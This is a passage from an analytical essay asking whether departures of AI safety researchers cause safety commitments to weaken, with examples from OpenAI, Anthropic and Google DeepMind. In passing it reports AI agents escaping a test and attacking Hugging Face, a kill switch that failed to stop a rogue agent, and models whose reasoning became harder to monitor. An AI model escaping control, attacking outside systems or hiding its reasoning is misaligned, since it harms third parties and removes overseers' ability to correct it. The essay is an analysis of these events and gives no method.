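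This would take far more observations than the public record contains. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 30% and 50% at the 5% significance level, a study would need about 90 proposals from when the advocates were in post and about 90 from when they were not. Zhu counted 19 revisions across the seven developers that had published more than one labelled version. OpenAI had published only two versions, so it had only one revision to study. Splitting the revisions into individual changes produces hundreds of data points, but the same people usually approved all the changes in a revision together, so the changes are not independent tests of whether those people mattered.

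Published revisions also include only the proposals that passed. If advocates matter, their main effect may be on drafts that never became policy, which outsiders can't count. To measure that effect, companies would have to keep dated records of rejected proposals too, along with who was on staff, who objected and how much commercial pressure there was at the time.

Feedback could also run the other way. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, describes elite researchers leading a rebellion within their own companies. If a colleague's resignation prompts those who remain to organise, the next proposal to weaken a commitment may face more opposition even though fewer people are left to oppose it. A headcount would then show the company losing advocates while their influence was growing, so the records would need to cover objections and their outcomes as well as departures.

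## Dismissals, reassignments and merged safety teams

Anyone counting departures would also need to know who decided on each one. When management dismisses a safety researcher, moves her to another job or closes her team, the same executives may also have planned to weaken the commitment she defended. The order of the two decisions is therefore weak evidence of whether one caused the other.

Suppose a head of testing refuses to shorten the tests. Management moves her to a research post in May and shortens the tests in June. If executives moved her because she refused, they had already decided by May to shorten the tests, even though the commitment weakened only after her reassignment. The commitment might well have lasted longer if she had kept her post, so her removal mattered, but only as the means of carrying out that decision.

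Management might instead have moved her in a reorganisation that had nothing to do with testing, and the tests might then have got shorter because nobody took over her job of defending them. Or it might have disciplined her for something unrelated, such as misusing company data.

If a company removed a safety employee in order to weaken a commitment, there should be a dispute between her and the people who removed her, a weaker or more agreeable successor, and a quick decision in management's favour. A genuine reorganisation should affect departments that have nothing to do with safety, and its plan should predate the dispute. Genuine discipline should rest on a dated breach of a written rule, with similar penalties for people who broke the same rule but had no opinions about safety. The comparison of penalties matters most, because a manager who wants to dismiss someone for her criticism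 can cite a real breach of a rule that is widely ignored.

### The mission alignment team

In February 2026, the newsletter Platformer reported that OpenAI had dissolved its mission alignment team, which the company had set up in 2024 to keep its models safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values. OpenAI called this a "routine reorganisation" (Panda, 2026, *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’*). Joshua Achiam, who had led the team, became chief futurist and would study how AI might change the world and how people would respond. OpenAI moved the other six or seven members to different teams, but the reports did not include which ones.

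OpenAI's explanation is plausible. Nobody seems to have lost a job, and no dispute between the team and management is publicly known. As far as is known, no public promise comparable to the one about computing power for Superalignment depended on the team.

However, Achiam's new job was further from the models, and it was unclear whether he would have a team. He resigned in July, a few days before news that OpenAI's head of safety systems was also leaving, according to Gizmodo. In 2024, Aleksander Mądry also lost a safety post without leaving the company.

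The closure is best described as a reorganisation, mostly for lack of evidence of anything else. It can't support any of the three accounts unless someone identifies a commitment that weakened around the same time. For example, the closure would merit another look if the team had been reviewing launches and nobody did so after February.

### The July 2026 reorganisation

On 10 July 2026, Wired reported that Johannes Heidecke, who ran safety systems at OpenAI, was leaving and that the company was merging its safety and research teams under one leader. Heidecke had worked at OpenAI since 2021 and had succeeded Lilian Weng as head of safety systems in 2024. The safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice president of research and safety, and Saachi Jain would run safety systems until the company found a permanent replacement (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research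 as head of safety exits*).

Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the demands on safety were growing because OpenAI was "training models at a much faster cadence" and releasing them sooner. This is a reasonable argument for integration. A separate safety team that receives a nearly finished model has little time to change it, and even less when release cycles are shorter. Safety researchers who work alongside the people training it can spot a problem earlier. A joint head can also move researchers and chips to safety work without negotiating with another department.

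OpenAI had made a similar argument when it closed the Superalignment team in 2024. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that the company said it was "integrating the group more deeply across its research efforts".

The opposing argument is about who decides whether to delay a model. aidatumpoint points out in *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety* that Glaese reports to Chen. If a safety team wants a delay and the researchers don't, executives can settle the matter inside the research division, and the chief executive may never hear about it. The faster cadence Chen cited also makes such disagreements more likely.

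It is unclear how much the merger changed. According to Stan, it was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put safety under a research lead, so safety may not have been very independent before the merger. Glaese had also led OpenAI's alignment work, so the company was not handing safety to an outsider.

OpenAI rated its Astra model "critical" about two months after the merger, so the early results don't support the fear that the new structure would stop it from applying its own rules. But the rating came after a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test in July and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models. That attack would have made executives more cautious under almost any structure.

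A second change came at the end of July. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team. OpenAI denied it, and a spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the two sides agree that senior staff in existing teams are now separately responsible for risks such as biology and cybersecurity. They disagree about whether that amounts to disbanding the team.

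Constantin was mainly concerned that no single team had a complete view any more. The Hugging Face attack was partly a cybersecurity problem and partly a failure to control the agents, so with responsibility divided, each team might have left it to another. Jain could prevent this if she has the time and authority.

Dylan Scandinaro, who joined from Anthropic in February to lead the team, stayed at OpenAI to work on self-improving AI, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*. The Italian news agency thought that OpenAI had closed too many safety teams for the closures to be an organisational coincidence. Testing that would require comparing how often OpenAI closes or splits safety teams with how often it does the same to other teams.

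There was a lot of turnover elsewhere at OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that the revenue chief, Denise Dresser, was leaving, and lists Heidecke, Achiam, the head of ethics Chloé Bakalar and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, among recent exits. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) adds the former chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, and says Fidji Simo, once regarded as Sam Altman's deputy, had moved to a part-time advisory role. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and had just bought back nearly $7 billion of them. Its annual revenue had grown from $24 billion to about $40 billion since the end of 2025, but Anthropic's had grown from $9 billion to $47 billion by May.

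This fits the first half of the common-cause account, because preparing for a share sale and competing with a faster-growing rival could unsettle both safety staff and sales executives. The second half lacks support, because the reorganisation changed who reports to whom, but there is no clear evidence that it weakened a particular commitment.

Heidecke had publicly defended OpenAI's shorter safety tests in 2025, so he also does not look like an opponent whom management needed to remove. He may have left because the company had put someone above him, in which case he would have been protesting his loss of influence rather than a broken promise.

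### The October 2026 dismissals

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on AI safety at OpenAI and wanted to keep its models monitorable, meaning that people can follow a model's reasoning well enough to catch it misbehaving. Many models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a paper, co-authored by Wang, arguing that developers should preserve this way of seeing how models make decisions.

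The fullest account of what followed is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Hindustan Times. In the summer of 2026, employees of several AI companies discussed efforts to build models that could reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, wrote a proposal asking companies not to build such models. Balesni posted it in an OpenAI chat channel whose members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive.

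Meanwhile, Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face attack with Greenblatt's help. He says he warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access. Glaese wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property, and the company allowed a limited inquiry.

On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the reporting "confused". Within weeks OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had exchanged disappearing Signal messages with the outsider whom security staff suspected. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt. About a week later, OpenAI fired all three in simultaneous meetings. The firings became public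 on 1 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026).

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a note in which OpenAI's research leaders wrote that the investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined" in the researchers' open letter, and that the company had never fired anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman said that OpenAI had not approved the messaging app Signal, though the researchers' use of it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

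OpenAI has a good case. Model designs are among its most valuable secrets, and an employer can't check what staff told an outsider if the messages have disappeared. The researchers' views can't have surprised the company, since Korbak and Balesni had published them before joining.

The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company and say OpenAI never explained in writing what they had mishandled. In posts quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally he was fired for how he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason was his months of warnings about monitorability. Balesni says OpenAI told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that, according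 to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, and that he believes the company fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

OpenAI gave Wang a different reason, saying she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove that access almost a year earlier, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem, so the company's objection is unclear.

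Nobody has publicly shown that any of the three or Greenblatt leaked anything, and Greenblatt denies being The Information's source. Nor has anyone shown that OpenAI fired the three for their opinions. Their arguments about monitorability and access came before the dismissals, but so did the leak, and the same people were close to both. OpenAI's investigators also questioned other employees. The researchers' explanation would become much more likely if some of those employees had used Signal in the same way and kept their jobs, and OpenAI's would become much more likely if it had also fired people who had no interest in safety.

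In an earlier case, in April 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who had both worked on the Superalignment team, for allegedly leaking information. According to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, it was unclear what they were supposed to have leaked. Two such episodes could indicate that OpenAI uses leak inquiries against its critics, but even a fair rule about secrecy would catch safety researchers more often than most engineers, because they often work with outside organisations.

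The dismissals could weaken safety work even if OpenAI was right about the breach. Korbak says former colleagues told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise concerns. If so, OpenAI lost three advocates and some of the influence of those who stayed. Korbak's account is second-hand and comes from someone the company had just fired, and OpenAI says critical debate about safety happens there every day.

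### Monitorability and outside evaluators, before and after

The three researchers had pressed for models that people can monitor and for more outside scrutiny. If their removal weakened OpenAI's commitments, the effect should show in these two areas.

There is little sign of a change for the worse on monitorability after the dismissals. If The Information was right about Astra, the model had become harder to monitor while all three still worked at OpenAI. In their note, the research leaders agreed with the letter that preserving monitorability "requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI". They didn't rule out any particular design, and waiting for the whole industry would leave OpenAI free to act as it liked in the meantime. But Balesni had also proposed an agreement between companies. OpenAI later released data on its models' perplexity (a measure of how hard a text is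 to predict) over time, which thezvi called an excellent sign in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

The commitment on outside evaluators is easier to trace. From 21 July to 11 August, before the dismissals, OpenAI piloted embedded evaluations, in which outside researchers work inside the company. On 12 September, Altman promised to match Anthropic's plan to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, about six weeks after the dismissals. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms of the pilot, which are a useful comparison.

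| | Pilot, July to August | Programme announced in November |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | One researcher each from METR and Redwood | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce; Apollo is sending six people |
| Length | Three weeks | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| Contact with staff | Some technical staff | For Apollo, pre-approved employees; others with OpenAI's involvement |
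| Publication | A broad summary, with no right to disclose OpenAI's redactions independently | For Apollo, two reports, with a right to explain how redactions affect the conclusions |

In most respects the November programme went further than the pilot. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions for its team, including whether people could detect a model's reasoning about subverting its controls. Korbak and Balesni had been arguing about a similar question. Korbak had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR, but METR is one of the four evaluators.

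The programme still fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could use the company's internal Slack (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. thezvi thought the programme plausibly met the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement AI companies signed in September, but not Altman's earlier, stronger pledge.

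Measured against that pledge, the commitment weakened after the advocates had gone, as the loss-of-advocates account predicts. But Korbak had already argued for wider access in the summer, when he was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, and the company still kept the inquiry limited, so it isn't clear that he would have had more success in November.

Commercial secrecy explains more of the evidence. A company that fears losing its designs to rivals has reason to hunt for leaks and restrict evaluators' access, whoever works there. Anthropic did promise METR employee-like access in October, but it too excluded information about model architectures. The common-cause account therefore fits this episode best, though it doesn't settle whether OpenAI treated the three researchers fairly. If the company fired them to silence them, secrecy was at least partly an excuse, and the firings were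 a way to weaken its safety commitments.

Draft contracts would help decide between these explanations. OpenAI said on 9 October that it was finalising its contracts with the evaluators, so earlier versions probably exist. If drafts from September allowed open conversations with staff and the company removed those clauses after the dismissals, the loss-of-advocates account would be much stronger. If the drafts were already as narrow as the final contracts, the dismissals probably made little difference to the terms. Some internal papers may emerge from a lawsuit that California's attorney general filed on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. He alleges that OpenAI put growth ahead of safety, which the company disputes and no court has yet tested. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, he also accuses OpenAI in the complaint of answering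 subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages.

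## What departing researchers' own accounts support

That lawsuit may eventually make internal documents public. For now, the best evidence of why people left is their own statements, which are easier to compare if we ask the same five questions about each. Was the person on the safety staff? Which decision did they object to? Did the company make that decision before they left? Did they mention a public commitment? What would have made them stay?

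Whether a researcher would have left anyway is the hardest question to answer and probably the most useful. If they would have, their departure is poor evidence that staff leave in protest at weakened safety commitments, even if their resignation letter is angry.

### Objections to one decision

Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist, announced in *The New York Times* on 11 February 2026 that she had resigned from OpenAI because it was introducing advertisements in ChatGPT. Tech Brew (2026) reports that she compared OpenAI's path to Facebook's and wrote that users had entrusted the chatbot with an "archive of human candor". OpenAI had promised to label the advertisements and keep them from influencing ChatGPT's answers. Hitzig worried that it would soon abandon those promises because its advertising business would give it strong reasons to.

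Hitzig left OpenAI after the decision she objected to, but before the weakening of its advertising rules that she feared. If OpenAI relaxed those rules a year later, the cause by her own reasoning would be revenue, even though the dates would suggest that her departure had contributed. It is also debatable whether promises about advertising are safety commitments and whether Hitzig counts as safety staff.

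Caitlin Kalinowski, who worked on robotics and hardware at OpenAI, resigned in March 2026 over how the company had handled its deal with the US Department of Defense. Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026) quotes her as saying that she left on "principle". She was protesting a decision the company had already made, but it was not her job to defend a safety framework.

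The clearest protest by a member of safety staff came from Alex Turner, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind who resigned over the company's contract with the US military. According to Shapira's *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*, Turner said the contract had no binding restrictions against autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. He also said it broke a commitment Google made when it acquired DeepMind. He might therefore have stayed if the contract had included binding restrictions.

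Turner told Shapira that people well known inside Google for caring about the ethics of AI "largely didn't act". If he is right, Google broke the promise while these people still worked there, so their presence wasn't enough to prevent it. But he was judging former colleagues after a bitter disagreement, and some of them may have objected in private.

### The departure of a framework's main drafter

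David Robinson left OpenAI at the start of October 2026 after three and a half years, during which he oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. In passages from his resignation essay that thezvi quotes, he also says he led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework, presumably the April 2025 version.

The April 2025 framework dropped several promises. Those changes are harder to attribute to safety advocates leaving, because the person in charge of drafting the framework cared enough about safety to resign over it about eighteen months later. He may have lost arguments about the text, or he may have thought the new version was better. None of his widely quoted complaints is about those changes.

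He titled his essay in *The Atlantic* "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* quotes him as writing that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. He blamed what the company calls iterative deployment, releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge. He wanted AI companies to copy the layers of redundancy at airports and nuclear power stations, so that one person's mistake couldn't cause a disaster. As far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience in aircraft or reactor safety.

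David Robinson said in a 2026 radio interview, WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, that the method had worked well for chatbots. But OpenAI now had agents that could act in the world, and he thought they required far more rigour than the company's systems had needed even a few months earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that his examples included the Hugging Face attack and a "kill switch" that had failed to stop a rogue agent.

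If Robinson is right, OpenAI could have kept every promise and still become less safe, because its models grew more dangerous while its practices stayed the same. None of the three causal accounts quite covers this, since they all explain a weakened commitment. Pairing his departure with the nearest policy change in a chronology would miss his point. OpenAI replied that it doesn't let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary.

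Robinson came closer than most to saying what would have made him stay. Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate*, a Romanian report that draws on Business Insider, says he could have stayed to fight for changes in staffing and culture, but current projects left him and his colleagues very little time for anything larger. He concluded that the incentive to change had to come partly from outside. This gives some support to the common-cause account, because he blamed rapid launches both for OpenAI's lack of care and for his own inability to address it.

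Robinson is a fairly credible witness on this. Joshua Achiam, the former head of OpenAI's mission alignment team, wrote that Robinson had not arrived with fixed opinions about AI causing human extinction. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* valued Robinson's background outside Silicon Valley, but cautioned that it is hard to work somewhere for three years without absorbing many of its assumptions.

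### Statements that name no decision

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026 and left the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wasn't safety staff, and he objected to the whole enterprise. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as writing that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff did understand the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first".

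Coxon called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure they were under, but he did not call it fake, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He also thought private companies shouldn't decide alone to build such systems. Anthropic could hardly have kept him by restoring its pause pledge, since his objection would have applied to any company in the race. His statement supports the idea that competition affects companies' conduct and leads some people to leave, but it doesn't link either effect to a weakened commitment.

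Mrinank Sharma's letter is vaguer. According to Entrepreneur, he didn't specify why he was leaving Anthropic, but wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". That could refer to a draft of the new Responsible Scaling Policy, to Anthropic's investors, to his own conduct or to something else. He planned to study poetry, so he had no obvious career reason to flatter or attack Anthropic, but even if the letter is sincere, its complaint is too general to be much evidence of why he left.

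In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Miles Brundage gave three reasons for resigning in October 2024. He wanted to publish more freely. He also wanted to be less biased about the industry, and to be seen that way. Finally, he had done much of what he set out to do, including telling executives and the board where he thought OpenAI fell short. He found it hard to say which reason mattered most.

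Brundage thought some limits on publishing were reasonable in industry and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's rules, but the limits had become too much for him. Fortune (2024) notes that Sam Altman had earlier criticised Helen Toner, then an OpenAI director, for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticised the company. Brundage didn't compare his situation to hers. Looser rules would have removed one of his reasons for leaving, but OpenAI could not have given him the independence he also wanted while it employed him.

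Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI. He added that OpenAI's leadership probably wouldn't dispute this, and that whether they were on track to be ready was a different question. He named no broken commitment and welcomed the company's growing investment in safety culture.

Miles Brundage's departure had little to do with any commitment, but it helped cause a second departure. Rosie Campbell, who had worked with him, later told colleagues that she was leaving too. After his exit and the break-up of his AGI Readiness team, she thought she could do more from outside, and she couldn't see a place at OpenAI for her kind of work. The company thus lost two advocates, though neither left in protest at a broken promise.

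### The answers side by side

The table adds the people whose accounts appear in earlier sections. Its last column is partly inference, because few of them said what would have persuaded them to stay.

| Person and company | Safety staff | Decision or problem | Before the exit | Public commitment mentioned | What might have kept them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI | Yes | Removal of three directors | Yes | Not as a reason for leaving | Leaders he trusted |
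| Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI | Yes | None in his parting statement | – | None | Not stated |
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | Yes | Too little computing power and priority for safety | Yes | Not in the quoted passages | More of both |
| Miles Brundage, OpenAI | Yes | Limits on publishing | Yes | None | Looser limits, in part |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | Yes | None | – | None known | Not stated |
| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI | Unclear | Advertising in ChatGPT | Yes | Promises about advertising, not yet broken | No advertising |
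| Caitlin Kalinowski, OpenAI | No | Pentagon deal | Yes | None known | Different handling of the deal |
| Alex Turner, Google DeepMind | Yes | Pentagon contract | Yes | Google's promise when it bought DeepMind | Binding restrictions |
| Shaya Zarkesh, Anthropic | No | End of the pause pledge; reversal on data retention | Pledge: yes; reversal: about the same time | The pause pledge | Confidence that Anthropic did more good than harm |
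| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | No | The race to build superintelligence | Yes | None known | Perhaps limits on every company |
| Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, OpenAI | Yes | Less visible reasoning in models; limits on outside access | Yes | None known | They did not choose to leave |
| David Robinson, OpenAI | Yes | Pace of launches and lack of rigour | Yes | None that he accused OpenAI of breaking | Time and staff to change the culture |

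Eleven of these people chose to leave. Among them, only Turner was clearly safety staff and also named a commitment that he believed his company had already broken. Leike comes close, but the link to the computing promise comes from anonymous sources, not from his own quoted words. Most of the others objected to something that had already happened, but not to a broken commitment.

The loss-of-advocates account gets little direct support either. Nobody in the table is known to have said that they kept weaker wording out of a safety framework and that the company adopted it after they left. This is only weak evidence against the account, because people rarely explain a resignation by listing the proposals they blocked.

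### Distrust of leaders and objections to policy

Commenters on Buck Shlegeris's *Ten people on the inside* disagreed about how to interpret such exits. One had the impression that only one or two of the safety staff who had quit a leading developer did so to protest against poor safety policies. Another counted about six people who had criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk as they left, including Brundage, Kokotajlo and Steven Adler. Fortune (2025) reported that Adler said on leaving that AI labs were taking a risky gamble with humanity.

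The first commenter objected that Brundage's stated reasons didn't include safety policies. The second agreed, but thought Brundage's harsh comments about OpenAI since then had made the connection clear.

A former OpenAI employee then said that both sides were confusing two motives. This person had left largely because OpenAI's leadership seemed untrustworthy, and bad safety policies had not been a significant factor. The former employee wanted better security at OpenAI, but argued that anyone leaving over security would first have checked what measures the company had and raised specific objections internally.

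The protest account also requires that the researcher objected without success before leaving. Leike's case fits, while Kokotajlo's looks more like the former employee's. Brundage had told executives and the board about the gaps he saw, but he didn't say he was leaving because they hadn't closed them.

The former employee also thought that many policies safety staff had pushed for, including some of the employee's own proposals, were useful mainly as hard-to-fake signals that a company took the risks seriously, but did little to reduce them directly. If many safety staff think this way, a company could drop a written promise without provoking any resignations. It could also drop the promise before any safety advocates had left, because none of them thought it worth defending.

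The second commenter eventually agreed that they had probably talked past each other by using "safety policies" in different senses. With the same people leaving for the same reasons, the number of protest resignations by early 2025 was one or two under the narrow definition and about six under a broad one that includes how leaders treat their staff.

### Which way the testimony is biased

Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit terms threatened departing employees' shares if they criticized the company. This hid protests, so the early evidence is biased against the view that people left in protest. Even a clause that a court might refuse to enforce can keep people quiet, because fighting it is slow and expensive. Criticism from people who risked their own money to speak is unusually credible.

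The end of those terms also distorts comparisons over time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 safety staff leave, five of them (25%) over a broken commitment and 15 for other reasons. Three of the 15 explain their departure publicly whether or not the terms apply. If only one of the five protesters speaks while the terms apply, protest accounts for one in four public statements, or 25%. If four speak once the terms end, it accounts for four in seven, or 57%, even though the reasons for leaving haven't changed. A run of angry resignation letters after May 2024 may therefore show only that people had become freer to write them.

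The example also shows how the silence of most leavers biases the evidence. Once people are free to speak, those with a grievance have more reason to do so than those who left for something like a shorter commute, so public statements make protest departures look more common than they are. Journalists may add to this bias. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* acknowledges its writer's natural sympathy for insiders who warn about problems that haven't happened yet.

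Confidentiality still applies after someone leaves. A researcher who objected to an unpublished draft or an unreleased model can't easily say so, and may write about values or culture instead. This makes protests against specific decisions look rarer than they are, and the decisions people do name are usually already public, such as advertising or a military contract. Sharma's resignation could have been over an undisclosed decision.

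Hindsight can make a resignation sound more like a protest. In 2024 Brundage described OpenAI as an exciting place to work. Two years later, in a reply to Robinson's essay, he wrote that he regretted helping to spread the idea of iterative deployment because it had given companies a "license to sloppiness" (quoted by thezvi). He then clarified that he had no regrets if the phrase only meant getting some real-world experience. If he explained his resignation now, he might well make it sound more like a protest than he did in 2024. His statement from that time is better evidence of his motives, unless he was holding something back.

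He had some reason to be polite. OpenAI had offered his next project funding, early access to models and credits for using them, on terms that gave the company no right to review his work before publication. He hadn't decided whether to accept. Altman had also commented on his draft. Anyone who hopes to work with a former employer, or for another AI company, has a reason to play down a protest, while someone starting a career in advocacy has a reason to exaggerate it. Robinson hired a public relations firm to handle the attention, though he said the decision to speak out was entirely his own. Coxon gave up his career in the industry, so he had little reason to worry about what a future employer there would think.

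Finally, these researchers influence one another. Robinson wrote that he agreed with other recent leavers and was joining a "parade" of former colleagues. He and Adler had commented on Brundage's draft in 2024. thezvi thinks Coxon's resignation prompted others to speak out. Several similar statements in a few weeks are therefore weaker evidence than the same number from people who had never met. Playtech reports that some critics went further and alleged a coordinated campaign to encourage government intervention. The people they accused denied this.

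### People who share the worry and stay

Most people who think AI is dangerous have not resigned. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied to Coxon that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one.

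Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, largely agreed in a personal statement that Nolan quotes. He wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI developers signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development.

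Hubinger and Marks are credible partly because their statements did not help their employer commercially. Anthropic had filed confidentially in June to go public, and reports suggested that the listing could value it at close to $2 trillion. But people who stay at a company are also biased, because they have reason to believe their work there is worthwhile. Hubinger and Marks's criticism of Anthropic is therefore stronger evidence than their reassurance that it is trying its best.

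A resignation letter that expresses fear of AI isn't evidence that the company has broken a promise. Coxon left and Hubinger stayed, although they largely agreed about the danger, so fear can't be the whole explanation for leaving. The two men may have differed mainly in what they thought they could achieve by staying. Robinson read Brundage's warning that OpenAI wasn't ready for AGI and then worked there for another two years.

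Some people who stayed reject the criticism, so insiders evidently disagree about whether iterative deployment is a safety failure at all. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon told Brundage that it had been a "massive success", and argued that if AI had now become too dangerous to develop much further, the company would have learned that from releasing its models.

### Whether staying would have saved a commitment

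The statements are good evidence of what each person cared about and the order in which they saw events happen. Leike knew whether his team was short of computing power before he decided to leave, and Turner knew what he thought of the Pentagon contract when he resigned. Both can also testify that a promise failed while they still worked there, so their presence wasn't enough to preserve it.

Departing researchers can't know what would have happened if they had stayed. Robinson thought the pace of work would have defeated him, while Brundage wrote that every role at OpenAI mattered and that safety work there was particularly worthwhile. These are forecasts that neither man could check. People who leave also have a reason to believe that staying would have been futile, since that belief justifies their decision.

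Robinson's departure may give outsiders an unusually good chance to check his forecast, because they can compare his successors' safety reports with the 12 he oversaw. If the new reports leave out tests or failures that he would have included, his exit may have weakened a commitment that he never accused the company of breaking. But a faster launch schedule could have made the reports less thorough while he was still in charge.

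## Commitments weakened without departures, and departures followed by stricter safety measures

That comparison will take time, but in some existing cases only half of the usual pattern occurred. Departures aren't necessary for weakening if a company weakens a commitment while its defenders still work there, and they aren't sufficient if a company tightens its safety measures after advocates leave. Such cases are more informative than another resignation around the time of a weakened promise, because all three causal accounts predict that pairing.

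A single clear case of a commitment weakening without a departure would refute the claim that commitments weaken only when their advocates leave, but not the more plausible claim that departures make weakening more likely. If a company drops a promise and nobody resigns, then breaking that promise wasn't enough to make staff leave in protest.

### Google's pledge on weapons

In 2018 Google promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Thousands of its employees had signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and some had resigned. On 4 February 2025 Google removed the promise from its AI Principles. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, cited growing global competition in AI and argued that democracies should lead.

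No prominent safety researcher is publicly known to have resigned from Google or Google DeepMind in the months before the removal. Alex Turner was still there and left later over a military contract. The commitment therefore appears to have weakened while its advocates were still at the company.

But some departures may be unknown. At the exit rate that SignalFire's data imply for Google DeepMind, a group of eight senior safety staff would have had a 39% chance of losing at least one member in the previous six months, and the press might never have learned of a quiet exit. The pledge's defenders also had nearly seven years to leave. If 12% of Google's staff left each year, only about 43% of the 2018 workforce would have remained by February 2025. Most of the pledge's original defenders could have left without any resignation that outsiders would connect with its removal.

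It's also unclear who was defending the promise about weapons by then. It is a safety commitment in the broad sense, but a researcher who works on keeping models under human control may never have had any say over it.

Google originally made the pledge after people had resigned, so its origin is also an exception, but one in which departures preceded a stricter commitment. The resignations can't fully explain the pledge, because far more people had signed the letter and stayed.

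### Google DeepMind's safety framework

Google DeepMind published a stricter version of its Frontier Safety Framework on the same day Google dropped the weapons pledge. The framework sets "critical capability levels", thresholds at which a model could cause severe harm unless the developer adds safeguards. Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* lists four versions of the framework.

| Version | Main changes | Direction |
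|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 17 May 2024 | Levels for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research | First version |
| 2.0, 4 February 2025 | Measures against models that deceive people | Stricter |
| 3.0, 22 September 2025 | A level for harmful manipulation; more oversight of models used internally; revised definitions of the critical levels | Mostly stricter |
| 3.1, 17 April 2026 | An additional kind of capability level; tighter security against misuse; a section on governance | Stricter overall |

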